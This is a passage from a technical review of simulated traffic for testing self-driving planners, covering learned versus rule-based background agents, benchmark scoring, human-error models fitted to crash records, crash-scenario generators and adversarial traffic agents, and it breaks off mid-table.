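The planner scores, however, contradict those of Hagedorn and colleagues. Both groups used the hard set, and several of the planners are the same:

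| Tested car | Hagedorn: IDM | Hagedorn: SMART | Peng: IDM | Peng: learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drive, replayed | 69 | 64 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and imitation) | 76 | 72 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 | 41 | 42.80 | 46.13 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
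| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

The two IDM columns agree closely, so the difference must come from the learned traffic. PlanTF's score barely changes among SMART drivers and rises 13 points among Peng and colleagues' agents. PDM-Closed loses two points in one case and eight in the other. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from IDM's simple behaviour, and that realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned planners.

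The top row suggests another explanation. A replayed human drive follows the same path whatever the traffic does, so its progress, speed and comfort stay almost constant, and its score can change only through collisions and close calls. If the surrounding drivers behaved as the original ones did, the replay should score about what it did in reality, which was 94 on the ordinary scenes. Hagedorn and colleagues got 80 with IDM traffic and 76 with SMART. On a random set of scenes, Peng and colleagues got 76 with IDM and 94 with their own agents.

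By this check, both IDM and SMART create conflicts that the real drivers didn't have, and Peng and colleagues' traffic doesn't. But their traffic can pass the check easily because many of its cars replay the recording. Imitation planners also tend to drive much as the human did, so they may benefit from traffic that stays close to the recording. Scores with full log replay fit this idea. On the ordinary scenes, PlanTF gets 85 with replayed traffic and 77 with IDM, and Diffusion Planner gets 90 and 83, while PDM-Closed gets 93 with both. This is roughly the pattern in *nuPlan-R*, even though neither replay nor IDM uses learned agents.

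So part of the imitation planners' gain may come from staying close to the recording rather than from reacting better. Both groups show that their agents resemble recorded driving more than IDM does. The two sets of scores differ because of how the surrounding traffic responds to planners' new paths, but neither group could check how real drivers would have responded.

### When cautious drivers block the road

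*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* varies caution directly. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes traffic agents that all run on one network, trained by self-play with varying reward weights. The network takes these weights as an input, so a tester can set them to choose a driving style. The aggressive style has a collision penalty of 0.2, while the normal and cautious styles have the same collision penalty, 3.0. The cautious style differs from the normal one in other ways. For example, it has a heavier penalty for abrupt movement, and it earns the arrival reward only if the agent reaches its destination at under 5 m/s, compared with 20 m/s for the normal style.

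The benchmark's score for a scene is

$$\text{score}=(1-C)(1-O)\,G\,\big(0.2\,s_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,s_{\text{align}}+0.3\,s_{\text{centre}}\big)$$

where C is 1 after an at-fault collision, O is 1 if the tested car leaves the road, and G is 1 only if it reaches its goal. The last bracket measures comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane. This is much less forgiving of delay than nuPlan. A planner that waits safely behind another car and covers 60% of the human's distance can still get 0.875 on nuPlan. Here it gets zero.

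On 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions, the average scores out of 100 were as follows:

| Planner | Aggressive traffic | Normal | Cautious | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 19.62 | 19.24 | 12.44 | 15.05 | 15.70 |
| PDM-Closed | 33.98 | 29.55 | 16.54 | 23.99 | 30.43 |
| SMART | 34.86 | 33.20 | 21.49 | 27.72 | 36.20 |
| Self-play | 58.44 | 54.05 | 44.34 | 46.69 | 48.50 |
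| PDM-Closed with self-play | 63.97 | 61.07 | 47.60 | 48.49 | 54.09 |

Of the three traffic styles, all five planners scored highest in aggressive traffic and lowest in cautious traffic. PDM-Closed scored more than twice as high among aggressive drivers as among cautious ones. It can't change lanes, so when a yielding car stops in front of it, it waits until time runs out and misses its goal. An aggressive driver might cut across its path, but then gets out of the way.

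The simulator may exaggerate this effect. It removes cars that reach their destination, crash or leave the road. Aggressive agents probably do all three sooner, which leaves the road emptier. Chang and colleagues made a similar complaint about self-play training. The benchmark also has no traffic lights or stop signs, so a hesitant driver gets no signal that it is time to go. Both features of the simulation would make aggressive traffic look easier than it is, but how much each contributes is unknown.

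The IDM and SMART columns help explain the disagreement about whether IDM traffic is too easy. Every planner scored higher with SMART traffic than with IDM in these difficult scenes, but higher with IDM in a second set of 1,000 random scenes. This matches Hagedorn and colleagues' finding that SMART drivers made lane changes easier and most other scenes harder. IDM drivers don't react to cars in the next lane, which matters a great deal when the tested car has to merge but little when it only has to follow a road.

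*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also had each style drive the tested car in IDM traffic. The aggressive style collided most, but the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. The paper's explanation is that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke dangerous situations. The result is direct evidence that more caution doesn't always make a driver safer, although the difference between the cautious and normal styles was small and might not hold among human drivers.

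The self-play planner has a different weakness, which is driving among cars unlike itself. It had almost no at-fault collisions among its own copies, but its rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars and showed no steady improvement over 100 billion steps of training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane keeping widened the gap. The planner had evidently learned what its own copies would do, and other drivers behaved differently. On the difficult scenes, it still had the highest score of the four basic planners in every kind of traffic, because it reached its goal much more often. A test using only self-play traffic would have shown that the planner reaches its goal but missed most of its at-fault collisions with other kinds of drivers.

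### Varied driving styles

*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents HDSim, a system for the CARLA simulator that gives simulated drivers human weaknesses by changing what they perceive. A language model turns a description of a driver into small programs that distort an ordinary driving model's view of the road. For example, an aggressive driver sees the car ahead as farther away than it is, and a drunk driver sees straight lane markings as curved.

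The paper reports that such traffic reveals up to 68% more failures than ordinary simulated traffic. *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*, a later version of the study by Li, Wu and colleagues, repeats the figure. It probably reflects a change in driving scores rather than a count of failures, since the largest change in the reported scores is a 67.6% fall for a driving model called AIM in aggressive traffic. A score can fall by two thirds without the number of crashes rising by two thirds, because CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction.

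InterFuser, the driving model that Li and colleagues tested most thoroughly, scored 100 in ordinary traffic. Its score fell by 54.5% among aggressive drivers, 52.3% among drunk ones and 21.9% among cautious ones. It finished its routes in both aggressive and cautious traffic, so both losses came from infractions such as collisions. Aggressive traffic was harder than cautious traffic here, the reverse of the result in BehaviorBench, where failing to arrive makes the score zero.

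These figures are rough because each comes from only 10 routes that InterFuser drove three times, and some combinations are hard to believe. Traffic in which every driver was both cautious and drunk lowered InterFuser's score by only 14.7%, less than traffic with sober cautious drivers did. A mixture of three styles lowered the score by 36.9%, far less than the worst single style did. Li and colleagues attribute this to different styles offsetting one another. The mixture is closer to real traffic, though a third of its drivers were both aggressive and drunk. Testing in such traffic can reveal faults, but the size of the drop in score doesn't show how much risk ordinary tests miss.

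### Scores that depend on the recording

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, object that some of the change in scores comes from the measurements and not from the traffic. They call a measurement log-coupled if its value depends on the path the human took, even when everything in the simulation stays the same. For example, if the human drove in one lane of an empty two-lane road and the planner drives the same way in the other, any rule that penalises distance from the human's path gives the planner a lower score for equally good driving.

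Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their own planner on 150 Waymo scenes against 25 rules. Two of the rules were log-coupled, one for tracking the recorded path and one for staying close to the recorded route. On these two, the planner complied 10.1 percentage points less than a replay of the human driver, which complies fully by definition. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the average difference was 0.04 points, though the planner did worse on some of them, including by 2.3 points on speed limits. As simulated drivers react more, the tested car gets fewer chances to follow the human's path, so Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that log-coupled measurements partly explain the score changes reported by Hagedorn and Peng and their colleagues.

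This was not tested on nuPlan, whose closed-loop score has no rule about distance from the human's path. The score depends on the human's logged drive only through progress. A planner gets less credit for the same journey if the human went farther, and may get none.

PDM-Closed's results allow an estimate of how much this objection matters. Its score fell by about four points on the ordinary scenes when SMART replaced IDM. Its progress fell by 2.8 points, which lowered the overall score by only 0.9 points after weighting. Adding the published changes in collisions, close calls, comfort, speeding and road departures brings the explained loss to about 1.4 points. The breakdown leaves out two multipliers, one for driving against the traffic and one for covering less than 20% of the human's distance. The second is more likely to explain the remaining loss, because PDM-Closed follows the centre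 of its lane. If so, the objection could account for most of the four-point drop.

The 20% rule is especially severe in queues. If the human crept forward 10 metres in 15 seconds and the simulated car ahead moves off a few seconds late, a planner that waits properly may cover less than two metres and score zero. This might partly explain why scores fell so widely in scenes where the human had been standing in traffic. Whether such a zero is unfair depends on whether real drivers would also have held the car up, which we can't tell from the recording because the traffic moved.

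The objection about progress doesn't explain all the results, though. A replay of the human driver always makes full progress, yet its score fell by four or five points with SMART traffic and rose by 17 or 18 with Peng and colleagues' agents. Those changes must come from collisions and close calls. Progress also can't explain why IDM cars collided with the tested car more often than replayed cars did.

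### Collisions, progress and rankings

If the masking argument is right, safer traffic should make a planner's collision record look better. Hagedorn and colleagues' breakdown partly supports this. Eight of the 13 planners, including all six imitation planners, had a worse record for at-fault collisions with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic. The other five, including CaRL, had a better one. In BehaviorBench, when SMART controlled the tested car, it had markedly more at-fault collisions if the other drivers were cautious or followed IDM, apparently because it misjudged drivers who yield.

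Safer traffic makes collisions rarer when the other drivers compensate for the tested car's mistakes, as an IDM car does for anything that moves in front of it. It may not help when the drivers are safe only because they are slow, or when their safety rule covers only their own lane. A simulated driver's own collision rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

How far a planner gets depends on where the other drivers yield. IDM cars leave room ahead of the tested car, and 11 of the 13 planners got farther among them than among SMART drivers. Cautious self-play agents stop in the tested car's way, and a benchmark that requires the car to reach its destination counts every blocked trip as a failure. A low score in that traffic may mean that the planner is too cautious, that the simulated drivers are unrealistically cautious, or both.

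Rankings have changed less than the scores. When SMART replaced IDM in Hagedorn and colleagues' tests on ordinary scenes, only two neighbouring planners near the bottom changed places, apart from ties. On the hard scenes, two pairs of neighbours did. Hagedorn and colleagues present CaRL's eight-point lead over PDM-Closed on the hard scenes as a result of the new benchmark, but CaRL already led by nine points in IDM traffic. Rankings were even more stable in BehaviorBench, where the four basic planners finished in the same order in all eight kinds of traffic on the difficult scenes. Their order was different on the random scenes, but it was again the same in all eight kinds of traffic.

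*nuPlan-R* is the exception. On its hard set, PDM-Closed dropped from second place to fourth and PlanTF rose from fifth to second. A developer choosing between a rule-based planner and an imitation planner could therefore reach opposite conclusions with two traffic models that are both presented as more realistic than IDM. Comparisons between planners of the same kind seem somewhat more reliable. PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid stayed within half a point of each other in Peng and colleagues' learned traffic, and Diffusion Planner scored higher than PlanTF on the ordinary, random and hard scenes, whichever traffic model was used. But PlanTF usually did better in Hagedorn and colleagues' small lane-change test, so even this order depends on the choice of scenes.

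## Simulated drivers that make human errors at human rates

To estimate how often a self-driving car will crash, a developer needs simulated drivers who are careful nearly all the time but fail about as often as people do, and in similar ways. Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to teach this, so some researchers use crash data. The traffic in the earlier planner comparisons was not fitted to crash records.

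### Letting a few collisions happen

One approach is to correct most of a learned model's collisions and deliberately leave the rest. NeuralNDE, which Yan, Zou and colleagues introduced in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), does this in four steps:

1. A behaviour model takes the recent movements of all the cars and works out how likely each possible next movement is. The simulator draws one for each car.
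2. A conflict critic checks whether these movements would make two cars collide.
3. If they would, the simulator usually hands them to a safety mapping network, which replaces an unsafe movement with a similar safe one.
4. In a small share of cases, the simulator lets the collision happen. The developers choose this share so that crashes are as frequent as on the real road.

Suppose the behaviour model would crash once every 3,000 miles on its own, and people crash once every 300,000 miles. The simulator should then correct about 99 of every 100 conflicts. This is still imposed safety, but its strength can be adjusted, and crashes still have a nonzero probability, which importance weighting requires.

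Yan, Zou and colleagues trained NeuralNDE on recordings from a roundabout in Ann Arbor. They report that it reproduced the rate, types and severity of real crashes and the statistics of near misses. The near misses are better evidence than the crashes because the developers set the crash rate more or less directly, whereas the number of near misses also depends on how the simulated cars drive. But a crash in NeuralNDE begins with an unlucky draw from a neural network, so it has no cause that a driver would recognise, such as looking away from the road.

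### Drivers who overlook other cars

In the Mcity tests that Liu and colleagues described in 2025, simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the SUMO simulator's standard lane-changing rule. The IDM settings were fitted to recordings that include American drivers. Because such rules are "designed for crash-free situations", Liu and colleagues added a human error model. At every time step, each simulated vehicle has a small chance of starting to ignore something around it for a while, such as another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign.

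Most lapses do no harm, because nothing that requires a response happens while they last. A driver might be travelling at 15 m/s, 26 metres behind a car at the same speed, which is IDM's desired gap with the settings given earlier. The car ahead starts braking at 3 m/s² just as the driver stops noticing it. If the lapse lasts two seconds, the driver can still avoid a crash by braking at 3.4 m/s². If it lasts four seconds, the cars are two metres apart when the driver notices, and a crash is unavoidable. The same mechanism produces other kinds of crash when the driver overlooks a red light or a car already on a roundabout.

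These errors exposed a fault in Autoware.Universe, the self-driving program tested at Mcity, that would have stayed hidden if the simulated drivers had always given way. When the program had the right of way, it didn't slow down for a car that was clearly about to pull out in front of it. It responded only once the other car was in its path. Liu and colleagues report that this led to several crashes, especially on roundabouts.

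However, the model has only one kind of error. The 2026 version of the study cites a national survey of crash causes in which recognition errors (failing to notice something) made up 41% of driver errors, decision errors 33%, performance errors 11% and sleep 7%. In the simulation, each vehicle has a chance of neglecting one of its six nearest neighbours for a time, and this one error has to represent all the others, including speeding, misjudging a gap and losing control.

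This substitution could change a test result even if the number of crashes is right. A driver who misjudges a gap sees the tested car and will probably brake at the last moment, but one who hasn't noticed the car won't brake at all. The tested car then has to avoid the crash alone, and the impact may be harder if it fails.

### Fitting the errors to crash records

Nobody knows how often drivers overlook each kind of hazard, so Liu and colleagues work backwards from the crashes. They run the simulation with a guessed probability pᵢ for each type of error i, and record how much each error contributes to each type of crash k. These contributions form a matrix A. They then look for factors Iᵢ by which to multiply the error probabilities so that the simulated crash frequencies match the real ones, R_k:

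$$\min_{I}\ \sum_k\Big|\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i-R_k\Big|,\qquad 0.5\le I_i\le 2$$

Here is an invented example with two errors and two types of crash, in crashes per million miles:

| | From overlooking the car ahead | From overlooking a crossing car | Simulated total | Crash records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| Crashes at an angle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.44 |

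Drivers in this simulation crash too rarely. Their crashes match the records if they overlook the car ahead 1.2 times as often and a crossing car 1.5 times as often. Rear-end crashes then total 1.35 (1.2 from overlooking the car ahead and 0.15 from overlooking a crossing car), and crashes at an angle total 1.44 (0.24 and 1.2, respectively).

The calculation assumes that twice as many errors cause twice as many crashes. Liu and colleagues call this a necessary simplification that holds only for small changes. They therefore limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again with the new probabilities, and repeat. If the first guess for an error's probability is ten times too low, the fitting needs at least four rounds.

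### Do twice as many errors cause twice as many crashes?

Liu and colleagues don't report a test of the assumption, but it should hold when lapses are rare, because doubling their probability then doubles the time that drivers spend overlooking something. It should fail only when lapses are so common that they often overlap, as they would for very bad drivers.

A more serious problem is that some crashes need two lapses. One driver pulls out without looking, and the other, who could have braked, isn't looking either. Crashes that need only one lapse increase in proportion to the lapse probability p, but crashes that need two increase with its square:

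$$R(p)=a\,p+b\,p^2$$

Suppose 20% of crashes need two lapses and the rest need one. Doubling the lapse probability p then multiplies the crash rate by 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.4. If every crash needed two lapses, the rate would quadruple.

Repeating the fit corrects for this. In the 20% example, a tester who wants twice as many crashes doubles p and gets 2.4 times as many. The next round lowers p by a sixth and gives 1.89 times as many, and the one after that gives 2.03. The assumption doesn't have to be exactly true for the final rates to match, as long as each round brings the rate closer to the target. With many errors and crash types, the process might settle more slowly or stop at an imperfect match, but the testers would see this in the simulated crash rates.

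The assumption could cause larger errors after the fitting, if someone used the matrix to predict crashes under different conditions. If phone use doubled, for example, the matrix would predict twice as many of the crashes that inattention causes, and miss the extra ones in which neither driver was looking. Running the simulation again with the higher probability would avoid that mistake.

### Different drivers with the same crash rate

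A simulation can produce the correct crash rate even if its drivers are unrealistic. In the earlier worked example, other drivers erred in 1 of 5,000 encounters, and 5% of those errors led to a crash with the tested car. The next table compares those drivers with others who err a tenth as often but whose errors are ten times as likely to cause a crash. The figures are again invented, and count only crashes that begin with another driver's error.

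| | Frequent, mild errors | Rare, severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Other driver errs | 1 in 5,000 encounters | 1 in 50,000 encounters |
| A human fails to absorb the error | 5% | 50% |
| Human crashes per 100,000 encounters | 1 | 1 |
| Errors absorbed per 100,000 encounters | 19 | 1 |
| Crashes by a car that absorbs no errors | 20 | 2 |

Both kinds of traffic match the human crash rate exactly, but a self-driving car that never reacts to other people's mistakes crashes ten times as often in one as in the other. If crash records are the only evidence, the simulation is sure to give the right crash rate only for a car that copes with errors as well as people do, and that car's crash rate can be found without a simulation.

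Counting near misses can distinguish the mild errors from the severe ones, since the mild errors cause 19 near misses for every crash and the severe ones cause only one. This is another reason NeuralNDE's match to real near misses matters. For the Mcity traffic, Liu and colleagues compared the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes with those of real ones. They also showed how speeds, traffic density and waiting times at lights varied in the simulation, but had no real data to compare them with. The length of a lapse creates the same difficulty as its severity, because frequent short lapses and rare long ones could produce the same number of crashes.

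This uncertainty could considerably change Autoware.Universe's estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, but it is very unlikely to change the conclusion that the program isn't ready for the road. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the program would still crash about 100 times as often as human drivers. For a car about as safe as a human driver, an error that large would determine whether it was judged safe enough to release.

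### Which crashes to count

The crash rate of the simulated human drivers at Mcity was within 3% of Michigan's rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles. Liu and colleagues fitted the error probabilities to Michigan's crash data for 2016–2021 and then compared the simulation with data from the same period, so the agreement shows that the fitting worked but isn't an independent prediction.

There is also a question of whether 3.00 is the right target. It is a rate for Michigan, while the simulated Mcity packs six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts into a small area. Real streets like that probably have more crashes per mile than a state's roads as a whole, which include long stretches of motorway. (For the mix of crash types and locations, Liu and colleagues used data from Ann Arbor, which is closer to what they simulated.)

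Minor collisions make a bigger difference, because a simulator registers every contact, including those that never reach police records. The San Francisco crash rate that Cornelisse and colleagues cited is more than 20 times Michigan's. The two places differ in other ways, but the choice of crash data evidently matters much more than the last 3% of the fit. Matching the rate of all simulated contacts to the rate of police-reported crashes probably makes the simulated drivers too careful at low speeds, where most unreported bumps happen.

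Liu and colleagues also excluded runs in which Autoware.Universe got stuck on the route, so the test leaves out some of the tested car's failures. That is reasonable if the aim is to count crashes in normal operation, but a car that stops without warning on a real roundabout may well be hit from behind.

### Copying how real crashes unfold

Crash totals don't show what drivers do in the last few seconds before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real crashes to fill this gap. Its system, CrashSim, draws on crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded everyday driving. Researchers had already reconstructed the paths of the vehicles involved. CrashSim also uses American government statistics on how common 16 types of crash are, and takes its starting scenes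 from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recordings of ordinary city driving.

CrashSim turns an ordinary scene into a crash as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, studies a map of the scene and picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the tested car. The prompt includes the real frequencies of crash types.
2. The system searches its collection for a real crash with a similar situation and similar movements.
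3. It copies the changes in position and heading from six seconds of that crash and applies them to the chosen vehicle, starting from where the vehicle is now.
4. A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving generates paths for all the surrounding traffic. The system steers the chosen vehicle towards the copied movements, and towards noticing the danger, reacting and colliding at about the same times as in the real crash.

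The human reaction distinguishes CrashSim's crashes from those of two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, which steer a vehicle towards a collision. Their vehicles mostly keep accelerating into the tested car. In the real crashes, drivers increasingly brake as the impact approaches, and they spend 32% of the sequence in an emergency response. CrashSim's drivers spend 22% of it that way, and only 12% if the system doesn't look up a real crash.

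Its mix of crashes is also fairly close to reality. When crashes are sorted into five broad categories, the total variation distance between the simulated and real proportions is 0.093, so about 9% of the simulated crashes would have to change category to match. Without the vision-language model, the figure is 28%. Lane-change crashes are still too common because nuScenes has so many cars in neighbouring lanes.

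As with the Michigan crash rate, some of this agreement is built in. CrashSim rewards its generator for copying the timing of real reactions and gives its vision-language model the real crash frequencies. A stricter test would compare its crashes with recordings from a source it had not used.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to make nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planners' scores differed by 0.08 on the original nuScenes recordings and by 0.58 on nuCrash. The dangerous scenes therefore distinguish planners that perform almost equally in ordinary traffic. Learning-based planners mainly had more severe collisions, while rule-based planners tended to lose stability or fail to complete their routes.

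But when CrashSim generated the crashes in nuCrash, the car to be tested was following its recorded path, so the other drivers reacted to that path and not to the planner's. The scenes then stayed fixed so that every planner would face the same ones, and the other vehicles apparently keep to their generated paths even if the planner does something new. A driver who braked because the recorded car was in the way will brake at the same moment even if the tested car has already moved aside. nuCrash therefore has the main weakness of log replay, although its recorded behaviour is much more dangerous. Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as future work.

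The set also can't provide a crash rate, because it matches the proportions of different types of crash but doesn't include the number of miles of ordinary driving between crashes. It is therefore better suited to finding faults than to estimating risk.

### Crash data without real crashes

*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), has a similar aim, but the crashes in its experiments are synthetic. For motorway traffic, the researchers took real cars that had passed the same place at different times in the German highD recordings and put them side by side as if they had met. For an intersection, they ran a learned traffic model until its cars collided. Each method supplied 7,000 dangerous moments for each of three collision types.

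Their system, CRAG, learns what each type of collision looks like from seven numbers, including the relative position, heading and speed of the two vehicles. During a simulation, it makes small changes to a learned traffic model so that a nearby vehicle moves towards the requested type of collision. Lu, Wang and colleagues compared it with a simple rule of their own, which picks whichever of the traffic model's predicted movements comes closest to such a collision. The table gives the share of runs that ended in any collision and the share that ended in the requested type.

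| Requested collision | Any collision: rule | Any collision: CRAG | Requested type: rule | Requested type: CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, left side | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| Motorway, right side | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| Motorway, front | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Intersection, left side | 5.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Intersection, right side | 4.6% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
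| Intersection, front | 5.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

CRAG causes more collisions than the simple rule in every row, and more of the requested type in every row but one. In the exception, where the requested type was a frontal collision on the motorway, CRAG produced one in only 0.6% of runs, less often than the rule did.

These results show that CRAG can steer traffic towards a chosen collision, but not that the collision resembles a human one. Lu, Wang and colleagues measured realism by comparing the vehicles' final positions with those in their own synthetic crashes. At the intersection, those crashes came from the mistakes of a learned traffic model rather than of people. The researchers plan to use real accident data in later work. The method might well transfer to such data, since it needs only the positions and speeds of two vehicles, but 7,000 real examples of each type of crash would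 be hard to find.

### Comparing the simulation with the road

Simulated drivers who crash at the human rate are useful for estimating risk only if a self-driving car's crash rate among them predicts its crash rate on the road. Liu and colleagues took a step towards checking this by repeating part of their test with a real car. They installed Autoware.Universe in a Lincoln MKZ and had it drive the car around the Mcity track among virtual cars that reacted to its movements. Autoware was given the virtual cars' positions, so it didn't have to detect them.

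Over several laps, the Lincoln had a variety of virtual crashes, which Liu and colleagues describe as consistent with the simulation. In the one they detail, a virtual car runs a red light, and the Lincoln slows down but still hits it. They don't give a crash rate for the track, so the comparison is rough. The track test also checks only half of the simulation, because a real car replaced the simulated one but the simulated human drivers stayed the same. If real people make different mistakes, the simulation and the track test would both be wrong in the same way.

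They also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child on remote-controlled platforms. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten tests, five with each dummy. This shows that testers can examine a commercial car without access to its software. But ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The test also provides no evidence about the simulated traffic, because the dummies followed a planned movement.

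Even repeating a simulated test can give a different result. In the prepared scenarios, Autoware.Universe passed six of 14 skills in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study, but not the same six. It failed to handle cars cutting in and cars drifting out of their lane in the earlier version, but passed both in the later one. It passed unprotected left turns and merging into a roundabout in the earlier version, but failed both in the later one. The number of cases had changed for some of these skills, from 53 to 91 for the left turn, and more cases give more chances to fail. A pass or fail therefore depends partly on which cases the testers choose. This variation would have to be small before a disagreement between simulated and road results could reveal much about the simulated drivers.

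Track tests could provide a much stronger comparison for a program this unsafe. At 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 33,000 miles of driving would produce a hundred crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 10%. Nobody would get hurt if the traffic were virtual, but the tests wouldn't show whether the simulated humans behave like real ones. Driving the same distance among real people would be unacceptable.

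Testers could check the simulated human drivers by fitting the error probabilities to one city's crashes and then, without adjusting anything, predicting the crashes in another city with different roads. They could also place a self-driving car with a long road record in the simulated traffic and compare its simulated crash rate with its real one. Waymo's fleet has driven enough miles for this, but Waymo would have to provide the software or run the test itself. If the simulation correctly predicted the crash rates of both the human drivers and the self-driving car, there would be much better reason to trust it for a car that has not yet been on the road.

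Liu and colleagues acknowledge two main sources of error, the simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people. They say that reproducing human driving over long periods remains a significant challenge.

### What regulators ask of a simulation

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. Manufacturers must show what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, that its data and algorithms are sound, what training and experience its users need, and that it suits the system and conditions being assessed. The United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving use the same five criteria.

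The amount of evidence these criteria require about simulated drivers depends on what the manufacturer wants to prove. Showing that a car can stop for a stationary obstacle requires accurate simulation of its brakes, tyres and sensors, but the behaviour of other drivers hardly matters. If the claim is that the car will crash less often than people do, the simulation also needs drivers that make realistic mistakes at realistic rates. A match between simulated and recorded crashes is weak evidence that the drivers are realistic if the developer used the same records to set their error rates.

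## Simulated agents built to cause failures

An adversarial agent is a simulated agent that its designers have optimised to make the tested system fail. It can cause the same crash as an aggressive driver or a driver who makes a mistake, but it responds differently to the tested car. Suppose the tested car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. An aggressive driver speeds up to get through first, but brakes if a crash becomes likely. A driver looking at a phone keeps the same speed whatever the tested car does. An adversarial agent adjusts its speed to arrive just when the tested car is in the way, so it slows down if the tested car hesitates.

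Such agents produce crashes far more often than simulated drivers that make mistakes at human rates, so they are useful for finding faults. But some are crashes that no human driver would cause or no car could avoid, and most recent methods try to exclude them.

### Rewarding failure and penalising implausible behaviour

Let y be a path that the adversarial agent could take, and F(y) a measure of how badly the tested system does if the agent takes it, such as the chance of a crash. People take the path with probability p(y) and the agent takes it with probability q(y). Many methods maximise some version of

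$$\sum_y q(y)\,F(y)-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first part rewards failure. The second penalises behaviour that differs from people's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best q is

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{F(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{F(y')/\lambda}}$$

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for self-play agents tied to a human model, except that it rewards crashes instead of penalizing them.

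In the earlier example, one oncoming driver in ten brakes late, and half of those crash. We can add one driver in a million who swerves into the tested car and always hits it.

| Penalty λ | Brakes promptly | Brakes late | Swerves into the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 94.2% | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | almost never | almost never | almost always |

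With a very large penalty, the agent drives as people do and the test produces few crashes. At λ = 0.1, the agent makes a common human mistake nearly every time. At λ = 0.01, the penalty has little effect and the agent rams the tested car. A tester who adjusts λ to get as many crashes as possible will therefore end up with an agent that rams the car.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) derives the same formula for ADV-0, a method that trains driving policies against adversarial traffic. It also reports that a moderate penalty worked best. With almost no penalty, training went badly, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the policy before it had learned much. With a very large penalty, the traffic rarely exposed a weakness in the policy.

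### Steering a diffusion model towards a crash

Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, in *Safe-Sim*, use a diffusion model trained on recorded driving. At each of the 100 steps in which the model refines a path, the program calculates a cost for the path and shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

$$J=\rho\,(J_{\text{coll}}+J_v+J_{\text{ttc}})+J_{\text{route}}+J_{\text{Gauss}}$$

The last two terms apply to every simulated car and keep it near its route and away from other simulated cars. The terms in brackets make a car adversarial by rewarding it for getting close to the tested car and by controlling its relative speed and the time left before a collision. The weight ρ sets how strongly the bracketed terms count. All the cars revise their plans twice a second, so the adversary can respond when the tested car takes evasive action.

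The tester can also choose the type of collision. The program finds where the two cars' lanes cross, then sketches a path for the adversary with an acceleration and a sideways offset likely to cause that collision, such as a side impact. It adds noise to this sketch and has the diffusion model refine it. Adding more noise lets the model move the path further from the sketch and closer to ordinary driving.

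In tests on nuScenes recordings with a rule-based planner, Safe-Sim's adversary hit the tested car in 43.2% of scenes, compared with 36.4% and 18.2% for the earlier generators STRIVE and DiffScene. Safe-Sim's cars also accelerated more like the recorded ones, in both strength and abruptness. Their distance from the recordings on this measure was 0.38, compared with 0.85 for STRIVE and 0.52 for DiffScene.

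However, this measure of realism can miss unrealistic driving by the adversary. When Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues removed the route and spacing terms, the adversary's collision rate rose from 23.9% to 53.5% and its off-road rate rose from 13.8% to 23.1%, but the realism distance stayed at 0.58. The distance compares averages over all the simulated cars, so one car that drives across a verge to reach its target barely affects it.

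Sketching the paths more than tripled the spread of collision points and made the collision angles more varied, but the relative speeds varied less. Increasing the weight on time to collision from zero to two raised the collision rate from 48.2% to 60.7% but slightly reduced realism (0.76 to 0.81).

Five planners gave these results:

| Planner | Collided with the adversary | Collided with other simulated cars |
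|---|---|---|
| IDM | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 38.8% | 37.3% |
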